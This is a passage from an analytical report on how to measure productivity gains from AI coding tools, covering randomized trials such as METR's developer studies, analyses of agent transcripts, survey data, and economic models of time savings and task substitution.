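Speed can be valuable with a new idea because it lets a company find out sooner and more cheaply whether the idea is any good. For example, Sumner planned to spend a week testing whether the model could rewrite Bun, and he didn't expect it to work. He decided to go ahead only after a few days, when a large share of the tests passed.

A simple model shows how much such a test can save. Suppose an idea has a probability p of being good. Building it in full costs K, and the result is worth V if the idea is good and nothing if it's bad. A prototype costs c and reveals which it is. The expected profit per idea is then:

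Build every idea: pV − K

Build a prototype first, then only the good ideas: p(V − K) − c

Gain from the prototype: (1 − p)K − c

The gain from a prototype is the cost of the bad projects that the company avoids, minus the cost of the prototype. If one idea in three is good and a full build costs $300,000, the company avoids an average of $200,000 per idea, so the gain from a $60,000 prototype is $140,000. If an agent cuts the prototype's cost to $10,000, the gain rises by the $50,000 saved, to $190,000.

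This assumes that the company would otherwise build every idea, which makes sense only if a good one is worth more than $900,000. If a good idea is worth $750,000, building everything would lose an average of $50,000 per idea, so a sensible company without prototypes would build nothing. The gain from a prototype is then p(V − K) − c, which is $90,000 with the expensive prototype and $140,000 with the cheap one, again a difference of $50,000.

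Cheap prototypes can add more when they make it worthwhile to try ideas that the company would otherwise have ignored. With the same costs and a value of $750,000, an idea with a one-in-ten chance of success would lose the company $15,000 on average if the prototype cost $60,000, but gain it $35,000 if the prototype cost $10,000. Many new apps find few users, though, so the chance of success may be lower than the people behind an idea believe. Below about 2%, even the $10,000 prototype loses money on average.

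Another assumption in the model is that the prototype correctly shows whether an idea is good. A rough version that an agent builds in a day might impress managers without showing whether customers would use it. In the original example, suppose the $60,000 prototype exposes every bad idea and the $10,000 one misses some. The cheaper prototype is the better choice only if it misses less than a quarter of them. It would have to miss even fewer if it also led the company to reject some good ideas.

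The model holds the cost of the full build at $300,000, although agents may reduce that too. If they halve it, the $10,000 prototype gains only $90,000 over building everything, because each bad project wastes less money. The company is still better off overall, but has less reason to test an idea before building it. The model also leaves out the value of reusing code from the prototype. Reuse would make prototypes more valuable, as long as the company doesn't have to maintain code that nobody meant to keep.

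## Trials that timed developers with and without AI

Randomized trials give a more reliable comparison than the engineers' own estimates for the Bun and Copilot rewrites. The early trials tested autocomplete. In a 2023 paper, Sida Peng and colleagues had freelancers write a simple web server in JavaScript, and those with GitHub Copilot finished 56% faster. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives a wide confidence interval for that result, from 21% to 89%. Zheyuan Cui and colleagues later ran field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reports that Copilot raised the number of tasks they completed by 26%, with the largest gains among less experienced developers.

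These percentages can't be compared directly, because one measures time saved and the other measures added output. Someone who needs 56% less time per task can do about 2.3 times as much in the same hours, whereas 26% more output means only about 21% less time per task. Inconsistent measures are common in this field. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found 187 different markers of productivity, of which a typical study used five.

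*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) also gives reasons to doubt that either result applies to ordinary work. A basic web server is unlike most software jobs, and AI models have probably seen many similar programs in training. The field experiments counted pull requests, and developers can easily split the same work into more of them.

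### Sixteen developers on their own projects

Becker and colleagues at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial using the AI tools of February to June 2025. It involved 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had five years' experience on their project, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

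Each developer listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use generative AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat window and agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They reported their own hours, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested, and usually recorded their screens.

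The developers defined the tasks before random assignment, so splitting a task afterwards couldn't make AI look better. The work on each task had to meet the standard of a demanding project, and time was counted until it did.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, at about two hours each. The average time was 34% longer with AI, but by chance the AI group had received slightly harder tasks. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression that uses each developer's forecast as a measure of difficulty:

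log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. The coefficient β compares tasks with and without AI that had the same forecast, and e^β − 1 converts it into a percentage. The main result was that tasks took 19% longer with AI, which corresponds to a β of about 0.17. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) gives the confidence interval as +2% to +39%.

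That interval only just excludes zero, and it was somewhat wider when the researchers used a method that accounts for the small number of developers, so the evidence for a slowdown is moderate. The evidence against a large speed-up is much stronger, at least for these developers and tools.

### Measured speed and perceived speed

Suppose a task takes an hour without AI. The developers' forecasts implied that it would take about 46 minutes with AI. After the trial, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, which would make it 48 minutes. The measured effect implies 71 minutes. The outside experts METR asked were even further off, with both the 34 economists and the 54 machine learning specialists expecting about 37 minutes.

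The developers were wrong about the difference AI made, but they could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't.

If a company's developers were like these 16 and it filled in Google's calculator from a staff survey, it would enter a large time saving even though timing their work would show a loss.

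Developers may have had reasons other than speed to like the tools. One told METR that work with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor. Less tiring work has value to a company even if it takes longer, but that value belongs under developer workload, not saved hours.

### Why the tasks took longer

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five and against six, and couldn't decide on the other ten. They warn that the trial was too small to test each one properly.

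Overconfidence is one of the five. The developers were free to work without AI, but most seem not to have noticed that it was slowing them down.

The developers also knew their projects very well, so AI had less to add. It slowed them more on the kinds of task they had done before, but it could help with unfamiliar ones. One developer who was new to Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change) thought AI had saved three hours.

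The models struggled with big, old projects full of unwritten rules. One developer described a line of code that had to stay for backward compatibility, a requirement the model had no information about. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one lost at least an hour on an attempt that he then threw away. In the recordings of AI-allowed tasks, people spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it, which together come to about nine minutes of a 71-minute task.

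Rule-breaking, misreported times and unfinished tasks do not explain the slowdown with AI. Developers used AI on only 3 of the 54 AI-disallowed tasks whose recordings the researchers checked. On tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% by the developers' own reports and 25% by the length of the recordings. Developers had promised to finish every task, and they left only seven undone in the AI-disallowed group and six in the AI-allowed group.

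Lack of practice is harder to rule out. Developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, but the one developer with more than 50 hours was faster with AI. After publication, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. Adding him to the experienced group changes its result from about 25% faster to roughly no difference, so a group of one or two people is too small to show much about the effect of practice.

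Becker and colleagues stress that the trial provides little evidence about new projects or unfamiliar code. It was also only partly a test of agents, because developers used Cursor's agent mode on 55% of the AI-allowed tasks, and the models they used are now far out of date.

*I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* reveals another weakness. The participant who wrote it held back tasks from the trial that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. If others did the same, the first trial missed some of the work where AI helped most. This became much more common in METR's next trial.

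### The second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part before. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. In the results below, a minus sign means tasks took less time with AI.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
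| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The change among the returning developers suggests that the tools had improved a lot, although six of the original 16 are missing from the comparison. The small effect among the newcomers is harder to explain, because their projects included smaller and newer ones, where AI should help more if the first trial's explanations are right. The two intervals overlap so much that the difference between the groups may be due to chance, and both include zero.

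METR considers these results unreliable evidence of the true effect, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers than before refused to do half of their work without AI, so the trial lost some of the people who expected the most from AI. One of the original participants wanted to help but was "torn" because he liked using AI so much.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which would reduce the cost of 800 two-hour tasks from $240,000 to $80,000. METR thinks the lower pay probably made recruitment harder, but that rising expectations of AI were the main reason for the difficulty.

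Developers who did join could still keep tasks out of the trial, and 30% to 50% of them told METR they had done so. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand, because being randomly assigned to do them without AI would be too painful.

### How missing tasks shrink the effect

Consider an invented developer with five tasks to do.

| Task | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Submitted? |
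|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug in familiar code | 4 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Add a setting | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Update the documentation | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Write missing tests | 6 | 2 | No |
| Move to a new version of a library | 14 | 3.5 | No |
| **Total for submitted tasks** | **10** | **9.5** | |
| **Total for all tasks** | **30** | **15** | |

AI halves this developer's total time, but the trial would measure a saving of only 5%. The gap would also be large in a regression like METR's, which gives each task equal weight regardless of length and would put the saving at 9% for the submitted tasks and 43% for all five.

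The coin flip makes the two groups of submitted tasks comparable, so 5% is a fair estimate for those three tasks, but not for the developer's work as a whole.

Leaving out a minority of tasks can hide most of the benefit, although METR thinks the distortion is somewhat limited because only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing. In the example, the two missing tasks provide 14.5 of the 15 hours saved. If the developer had held back only the library task, the trial would have found a saving of 28%.

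METR concludes that its results are probably a lower bound on the true benefit. That assumes developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, but participants in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI had helped them. Some may hold back tasks from the trial merely because they are unpleasant without AI, in which case the missing savings would be smaller than they think. Still, developers would be unlikely to mistake a 20-hour job for a 2-hour one, so METR is probably right that its results understate the benefit, though by an unknown amount.

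### Other faults in the data

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This is worse than leaving tasks out at the start, because the two groups of tasks are no longer comparable. If developers mostly gave up on tasks that were taking a long time, the remaining tasks done without AI would make working without AI look faster than it is.

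Some developers told METR that having AI also affected the quality of their code or how many tests and documents they wrote. Comparing hours alone would count the time spent writing extra tests but miss the maintenance they may save later. It would also make careless code look better than it is, because such code is quicker to write but may need more maintenance.

Agents made developers' hours hard to record. A developer might give an agent a bug to fix, work on something else for 40 minutes while it runs, and then check the result for 10 minutes. Logging 50 minutes for the bug and 40 for the other task would record 90 minutes of work in a 50-minute period. This was barely a problem in the first trial, because developers seldom waited long for the AI.

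Once they had agents, developers also shifted towards the kinds of work that agents do well. As with the Bun rewrite, the hours apparently saved aren't a real saving if nobody would have done the work by hand.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) takes the new data as a sign that recent models cause "material acceleration", but calls this kind of trial "now unreliable". The measured times alone don't fully support the claim of acceleration, which rests largely on what developers told METR and on the argument about missing tasks. Both are reasonable evidence, but neither gives a number that a finance department could use.

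### Trials that assign AI by person

METR has proposed several other approaches, including surveys and the study of agent transcripts. Three of its proposals are still trials. One would assign each developer to use AI for all of their work or none of it, so nobody would have a reason to withhold particular tasks. But developers who won't give up AI for half of their work are even less likely to give it up for all of it.

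A trial that assigns AI by person also needs many more developers than one that assigns it by task. Some developers are much faster than others, and this adds noise to the estimate unless each developer is compared with themselves, as in assignment by task. If half of N developers get AI and their typical times have a standard deviation of s, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 × 2s/√N on either side of the estimate. With 57 developers and an s of 40%, that is about 21 percentage points, which is too wide to detect a 12.5% saving like the one in Google's sample. Narrowing it to 5 points would take nearly 1,000 developers.

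Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial of this kind that began in March 2026, with researchers instead of software developers. Anthropic recruited social scientists who hadn't yet adopted coding agents, so nobody had to give up a tool they relied on. It gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code. Over six months, this group started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but didn't submit or post more papers.

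Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so more papers may follow. Many people in the control group also used AI: 35% used it for data analysis, compared with 42% of those given free access. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering an agent to people who could also get AI elsewhere, which is smaller than the effect of using one. The smaller effect may be more useful to a company deciding whether to buy licences, since some of its staff won't use them either.

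Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had already chosen to adopt agents. They produced more research than those who hadn't, but they may have been more productive to begin with.

### Fixed tasks and short trials

METR also proposes giving everyone the same task, as Peng and colleagues did. Participants then can't withhold tasks, and the results are easy to compare. But the researchers choose the task, and it may suit AI unusually well or badly. Developers also can't draw on the knowledge they have built up over years on their own projects, which seems to have mattered a great deal in the first METR trial.

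In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training an AI model. They were randomly assigned to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. The eight hours included only people's active work, not time when an agent ran by itself.

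Everyone in the pilot had AI, which presumably made recruitment easier, but it means the pilot didn't compare working with AI to working without it. A 1.8-fold gain over Opus 4.6 implies at least the same gain over working by hand only if Opus 4.6 doesn't slow people down. A company choosing between two models could use the result more directly, though it comes from a single task.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and All Hands AI likewise compared one AI tool with another. According to RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?*, they recruited 20 experienced Copilot users who were new to agents. The participants completed 60% of their tasks correctly with the agent OpenHands and 25% with Copilot. Among those who succeeded, OpenHands roughly halved active working time. The results are encouraging for agents, but the sample was small and All Hands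 AI makes OpenHands.

How developers use an AI assistant can matter as much as what it can do. Anthropic timed software developers in a trial designed to test whether AI assistance harms their skills. PPC Land reports that they took 23 minutes with an assistant and 25 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The assistant, which used OpenAI's older model GPT-4o, could have written complete solutions to both tasks in the trial. Only about a fifth of the participants let it do so, and some spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions.

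METR's third idea is a short, intensive trial, perhaps with higher pay. Developers who won't work without AI for months might do so for a week, and researchers could monitor more closely whether they finish their tasks. This seems like the most direct way to fix the second trial's faults. But a week is too short to show how much maintenance the code needs, and developers who are new to the tool may still be at the bottom of Google's J-curve.

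### Phased rollouts

A company can avoid taking AI away from anyone by introducing it in stages. It might give an agent to a randomly chosen half of its teams in January and to the rest in July. The teams still waiting serve as the control group. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) lists phased rollouts among its remedies. For that paper, Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of running trials on how AI affects human performance, many of them in biology.

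Their interviewees had trouble keeping both the tool and the control group constant. A vendor may update its model during a trial, so people who join late test a different product. Researchers can keep using one version, but the model may be a year old by the time the trial ends, and the results may no longer interest anyone. Control groups also use AI through everyday software. Even METR's first trial let developers use search engines on tasks where AI was disallowed, although some search engines use AI.

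Most companies have already bought their AI tools without random assignment. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) therefore compared 718 firms that adopted AI at different times or not at all. After firms adopted agents, their developers produced 23% more pull requests. Completed work items, which firms close only once the code is in production, showed no clear increase, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review, which took longer, with reviewers sending more changes back for revision.

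The researchers counted output instead of hours, so agents running in parallel couldn't distort their figures, and nobody had to work without AI. But they had to assume that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed in the same way. They argue that the timing of adoption depended largely on legal approval, security checks and similar steps, which have little to do with how fast a firm is growing. That is plausible, but a firm might also hurry an agent through those checks because it has more work than its developers can handle, in which case its output might have risen anyway.

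## Saved time estimated from agent transcripts and surveys

Coding agents keep a log of each session, so researchers can study how people use them without asking anyone to code without AI. METR became interested in these logs and in surveys after many developers refused to do half of their work without AI. Both methods are far cheaper than a trial, but neither shows how long the work would have taken without AI, so a person or a model has to estimate it.

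### 5,305 transcripts

In *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents* (2026), METR's Amy Deng studied 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from January 2026. They came from seven of METR's own technical staff, and she left out confidential ones. For each person and each day, she calculated a time savings factor:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

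The definition comes from Anthropic, which used it in *Estimating AI Productivity Gains from Claude Conversations* (2025) on 100,000 conversations with its chatbot.

To estimate the time without AI, Deng first had GPT-4o summarise the agent's actions, while keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then read the shortened transcript and identified which of the user's requests had succeeded. A request counted as a success if the user approved the result or moved on without complaint. Results that the user rejected or asked the agent to redo were failures and counted as zero. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful results by hand.

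Deng told GPT-5 to ignore work that exists only because of the agent, such as setting it up, having it explain its own code or fixing trivial bugs that an experienced engineer wouldn't have introduced. When the agent wrote a long design document, GPT-5 was supposed to count only the time an engineer would need to settle on the design.

Deng measured the time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message to Claude Code. Someone who types at 10:02, 10:07 and 10:34 is counted as spending 20 minutes. Someone who writes to three agents between 10:00 and 10:10 is counted as spending 10 minutes, not 30. If GPT-5 estimates that a day's results would have taken 90 minutes by hand, and the windows total 20 minutes, the factor is 4.5.

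The windows are a rough measure. A message that takes ten seconds to type counts as ten minutes, which makes the factor too low. But half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing isn't counted, which makes the factor too high.

| Staff member | Time savings factor | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Average number of main agents running | Active days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6 | 11.3 | 2.3 | 26 |
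| B | 6.3 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 19 |
| C | 5.1 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 18 |
| D | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 11 |
| E | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 20 |
| F | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 20 |
| G | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 11 |

With the statistical uncertainty included, the factors range from about 1.5 to 13.

The result for A seems implausible. His average hours multiplied by his factor come to about 130 hours of unassisted work per day. Over 26 days, that would be roughly 3,400 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. Unless he produced that much research for METR in January, the factor measures something other than productivity.

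### How far to trust the estimates

Deng compared GPT-5's time estimates with 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated eight more from the resulting pull requests and task descriptions. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, with a few larger misses. That is accurate enough to distinguish a factor of 1 from a factor of 10, but not 2 from 4.

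The human and GPT-5 estimates had a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, so GPT-5 was good at telling long tasks from short ones. However, the correlation would be just as high if GPT-5 had doubled every estimate, and GPT-5 estimated a longer time than the human in most of the 34 cases.

Deng suggests several reasons for this. GPT-5 tends to count a session as successful when the user quits. It is given one transcript at a time, so it can count work that the user undid in the next session. It also estimates the time a generic experienced engineer would need, while METR's staff mostly work on things they specialise in and would be quicker.

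Several staff members also estimated their own speed-up at the end of the day. All of their estimates were below the calculated factor, and most were below its 90% confidence interval. Even these lower estimates may be too high, since the developers in METR's first trial had overestimated how much AI helped them.

Epoch AI, a research group, used a similar method on OpenAI's public repository for its agent Codex. Three models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken by hand, and Epoch AI added up the hours for 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors did work estimated to take at least 24 hours by hand on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier.

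Nobody could do that much by hand in a day, but the result is weaker evidence of a speed-up than it seems. For a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, and 24 hours divided by 2.5 is a long but ordinary working day. Epoch AI also assigns work to the day on which people committed it, so if someone worked on a change for a week and committed it all on Friday, the whole week's work would count toward Friday. The growth over time is more convincing than the level, although the 2% represents only two days out of 101.

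### Several agents at once

In Deng's study, people who ran more agents at the same time tended to have higher factors. Staff member A often has more than ten terminal sessions open. His detailed plans and instructions for checking the work sometimes let an agent run by itself for one to three hours while he starts others.

Part of this link follows from the arithmetic. If A writes to two agents in the same ten minutes, GPT-5 counts the output of both but counts the ten minutes only once. This measures saved time fairly as long as both agents do useful work. It doesn't include the strain of supervising them, which belongs under developer workload.

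Deng can't show that running several agents caused the higher factors. A may have had more work that was easy to divide, and one person accounts for much of the pattern. Still, she points out that METR's first trial had developers complete tasks one at a time. If running agents in parallel is a large part of their benefit, such a trial won't measure it.

### Why the factor is an upper bound

Deng calls the factor a "soft upper bound" on the productivity gain, meaning the true gain is probably, but not certainly, lower.

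One reason is that people don't use Claude Code all day. Deng gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with it, at a factor of 4, and four hours in meetings, where it makes no difference. Without AI, the same work would have taken 4 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 20 hours. It took eight, so the overall factor is 20 / 8 = 2.5.

The same calculation greatly reduces the other staff members' factors. D used Claude Code for about two hours on an active day, at a factor of 3.9. If the rest of an eight-hour day went at normal speed, D's overall factor is about 1.7. G's is less than 1.2. D and G each used Claude Code on only 11 days of the month.

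The overall factor could exceed this bound if AI helps even more with work that the transcripts don't cover. Suppose the researcher replaces two of the four hours of meetings with chatbot-assisted writing. The overall factor would exceed 4 if the chatbot made the writing more than seven times as fast. Deng thinks this is unlikely for METR's staff.

The other main reason is that people do different work when they have an agent. Deng cites an internal Anthropic survey in which 27% of the work done with Claude wouldn't have been done otherwise. In her own check, one staff member would have skipped the equivalent of 3.5 of 8 pull requests without AI. Those made up about 47% of the estimated time for all eight, but as with the Bun rewrite, that time wasn't really saved, because no one would have spent it without AI.

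### Three measures of uplift

*Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), also from METR, separates three quantities that people often call by the same name. Old tasks are those a person would do in a typical day without AI. New tasks are those the person chooses once AI is available, whether or not it helps with each one.

Uplift on old tasks = time for the old tasks without AI / time for the old tasks with AI

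Uplift on new tasks = time for the new tasks without AI / time for the new tasks with AI

Uplift in value = value of the work done with AI / value of the work done without AI

A company calculating its return wants to know the uplift in value. Transcripts approximate the uplift on new tasks, but only those where people used the agent.

In METR's example, an engineer spends four hours of an eight-hour day writing documents and four writing pull requests, and each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, so daily output goes from four documents and four pull requests to four documents and eight pull requests.

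With AI, the old tasks would take 4 + 2 = 6 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 33%. Without AI, the new tasks would take 4 + 8 = 12 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 50%. To get the uplift in value, one also needs to know how much the work is worth. METR assumes this formula:

value = √(documents × pull requests)

Under this formula, each kind of work is worth more when there is more of the other, and the best plan is always to spend half the day on each. The value rises from √16 = 4 to √32 ≈ 5.66, about 41%.

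In a more extreme example, where a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the three results differ much more.

| | Pull request: one hour to half an hour | Pull request: five hours to one hour |
|---|---|---|
| A day without AI | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
| A day with AI | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| Uplift on old tasks | 8 / 6, or +33% | 8 / 4.8, or +67% |
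| Uplift in value | √32 / √16, or +41% | √16 / √3.2, or +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 12 / 8, or +50% | 24 / 8, or +200% |

In both examples, the uplift in value lies between the other two. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove that this is always so under certain assumptions:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

In the less extreme example, the engineer could use AI to finish the old tasks in six hours and do a third more of everything in the other two. That would raise the value of the day's work by 33%, so the best use of the day must raise it by at least 33%.

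Without AI, the new mix of work would take the engineer 12 hours, so an eight-hour day would be enough for only two-thirds of it, worth 3.77 (two-thirds of 5.66). The engineer instead chose four of each, worth 4, so the day without AI was worth at least two-thirds as much as the day with it. The upper limit on the uplift in value is therefore 50%.

Economists use the same argument to measure the cost of living, with money in place of time. METR traces it to a 1924 paper by A. A. Konüs.

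The proof assumes that people divide a fixed amount of time among tasks to produce the most value, and that they know how much AI speeds up each task. It also assumes that doing twice as much of every task produces twice the value.

If people are wrong about where AI helps, the order can reverse. For example, the engineer in the first column might mistakenly believe that AI speeds up writing documents, and spend the two spare hours writing two more. The new tasks are then six documents and four pull requests, which would take ten hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 25%. The value rises by about 22%. Both are below the 33% uplift on old tasks.

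METR mentions other ways the assumptions can fail. People may use a slow tool today because they expect to get faster with practice, and employees don't always try to maximise the value of their work. The division into tasks is also subjective. One person might count "fix a bug" as one task, while another might split it into finding the fault, repairing it and writing a test.

A company can't calculate the gain in output from a speed-up without knowing how people rearrange their work. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, considers a fivefold speed-up on work that took 10% of someone's time before AI. If that work is useful only in fixed proportion to the rest, output rises by 8.7%. If the person keeps spending 10% of their time on it, output rises by 17.5%. If it can easily replace other work, the person shifts time towards it, and the gain might be 40%.

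If the 10% is instead the share of time after AI arrived, the 8.7% and the 40% swap places. A company can narrow this down by recording how its developers divide their time before and after adopting agents.

### Cadillac tasks

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for something people do only because it takes so little time with AI. Cunningham compares AI to a price cut that makes a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota while other cars' prices don't change. A Toyota buyer who switches to the Cadillac gets a better car but gains less than the full difference between the old prices, because the Cadillac was never worth that much extra to them.

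Cunningham and Whitfill describe how one of them started building personal apps with Claude Code once the model Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. An app that would have taken him months now took minutes. But he had built almost no apps before, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him.

A dashboard might take 25 hours to build by hand and one hour with an agent. A developer who would build it only with an agent presumably thinks it is worth at least one hour of other work but less than 25, so the gain is between zero and 24 hours. At $88 an hour, based on the $176,000 a year in Google's sample calculation, a transcript study would value the saving at $2,112, but the real benefit could be close to zero.

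Deng found a likely case among A's transcripts. A sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification. GPT-5 estimated that the work would take 785 minutes by hand, which gave a time-savings factor of 196. Without an agent, someone would probably have looked at three or four of the tools and picked one.

Cadillac tasks can be worth doing. The comparison of 23 tools took only a few minutes and may have turned up a better one. But it would be a mistake to value the result at the 13 hours it would have taken by hand.

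They also affect estimates based on the amount of code people write. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, uses Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In his simplest model, if coding took a share β of people's time before AI and code output rises by a factor M, total output rises by a factor of M^β. If coding took half their time, total output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

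Kwa shows that this result barely changes if coding is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work, but the share of time spent coding matters much more. He chose a half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. With the 15% that Houck and colleagues give for Microsoft's developers, the same formula gives only 1.4.

The eightfold rise may also exaggerate the amount of useful code. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa also lists barely useful code written at METR, such as a program that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other. He still thinks Anthropic's researchers probably produce more than twice as much as they would without agents, and he considers 2.5 times a reasonable central estimate, but others at METR disagree.

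### What 349 technical workers reported

Surveys are another way to estimate value. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 other researchers and 48 founders or managers. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code.

METR asked respondents how much faster AI made their work. It also asked three questions about value, including how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

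The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question. This fits METR's theory that people shift towards tasks that AI speeds up, though METR had expected a larger gap between speed and value. METR calculates that someone who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand has a speed factor of 3.9, even if the website is worth very little.

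The choice between the questions greatly affects the calculated return. A factor of 3 means saving 67% of the time the work would have taken, while a factor of 1.4 means saving 29%. With those savings and no other changes, the return for Google's sample company would be about 610% and 210%, respectively.

Both returns are probably too high for an ordinary company. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to do so. METR also recruited through its staff's contacts and X. It paid about 70% of the participants an average of $200. The payments should have attracted some people with no particular interest in AI, but wouldn't make the sample representative.

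Survey answers may also be inflated. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. An error that large would mean that a reported saving of 29% was actually a loss. Those developers used older tools on unusually demanding projects, so subtracting 40 points from every survey result would be wrong, but the possible error is at least as large as some of the reported gains.

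METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR weakly favors the explanation that these employees knew about the earlier trial and corrected their answers accordingly. They might also have overcorrected, or have jobs in which AI helps less.

METR examined the seven people who answered 10 times or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It doubted two more because their descriptions of what their agents could do seemed too good. A fifth appeared to have agents doing an impressive quantity of work, though METR suspected that the value had risen less than the quantity. The other two hadn't given enough detail to judge.

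Respondents' answers to the different value questions were moderately correlated, and METR removed only 10 of the original 359 responses for poor quality. This suggests that most respondents took the questions seriously. Their answers could still be wrong, because someone who overestimates AI's help will probably do so on every question.

The median participant also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence. Nobody actually had to pay, some people offered more than their whole salary, and employers receive most of the value of their employees' extra work.

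### Why METR still runs surveys

METR thinks surveys are worthwhile because every alternative also has limitations. Benchmarks cover a narrow range of tasks and often make AI look more capable than it is in practice. Trials are expensive, and become more so as developers give up more by working without AI. Data from ordinary use are plentiful but subject to selection effects.

Surveys are cheap, easy to run inside a company, and can cover many kinds of work. They can also collect information that isn't in any log, such as what people would have worked on without AI. Surveys have tended to show larger gains than experiments, but most of the experiments were done in 2024 or earlier with weaker tools, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from wishful thinking.

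The usefulness of a survey depends heavily on its design. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that an internal survey of how staff used the company's models provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. METR advises companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to question managers or productivity researchers before individual developers. Managers are closer to decisions about AI spending and may be less attached to the tools, although a manager who chose a tool has reasons to defend it.

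METR would also like to make the hypothetical question about salary real by taking away some participants' AI access for a month, and to survey the same people again. Their median estimate of the gain in value was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. A repeat survey could at least show whether the gain they report for March 2027 matches their forecast.

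## Code written and software released by 100,000 GitHub developers

METR's transcript and survey studies rely on someone's guess at how long the work would have taken without AI. GitHub's records instead show what developers produced each week before and after they adopted a tool. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses these records to study more than 100,000 developers. It measures how much more code they wrote and how much of that increase carried through to software releases.

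### Three generations of tools

The first generation of tools in the study is autocomplete, represented by the 2022 version of GitHub Copilot. The second is interactive agents, which edit and run code while the developer watches and approves. Claude Code and Copilot's agent mode usually work this way. The third is autonomous agents, which work on a task unattended and open a pull request when they finish. The study covers two of these, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's cloud agent.

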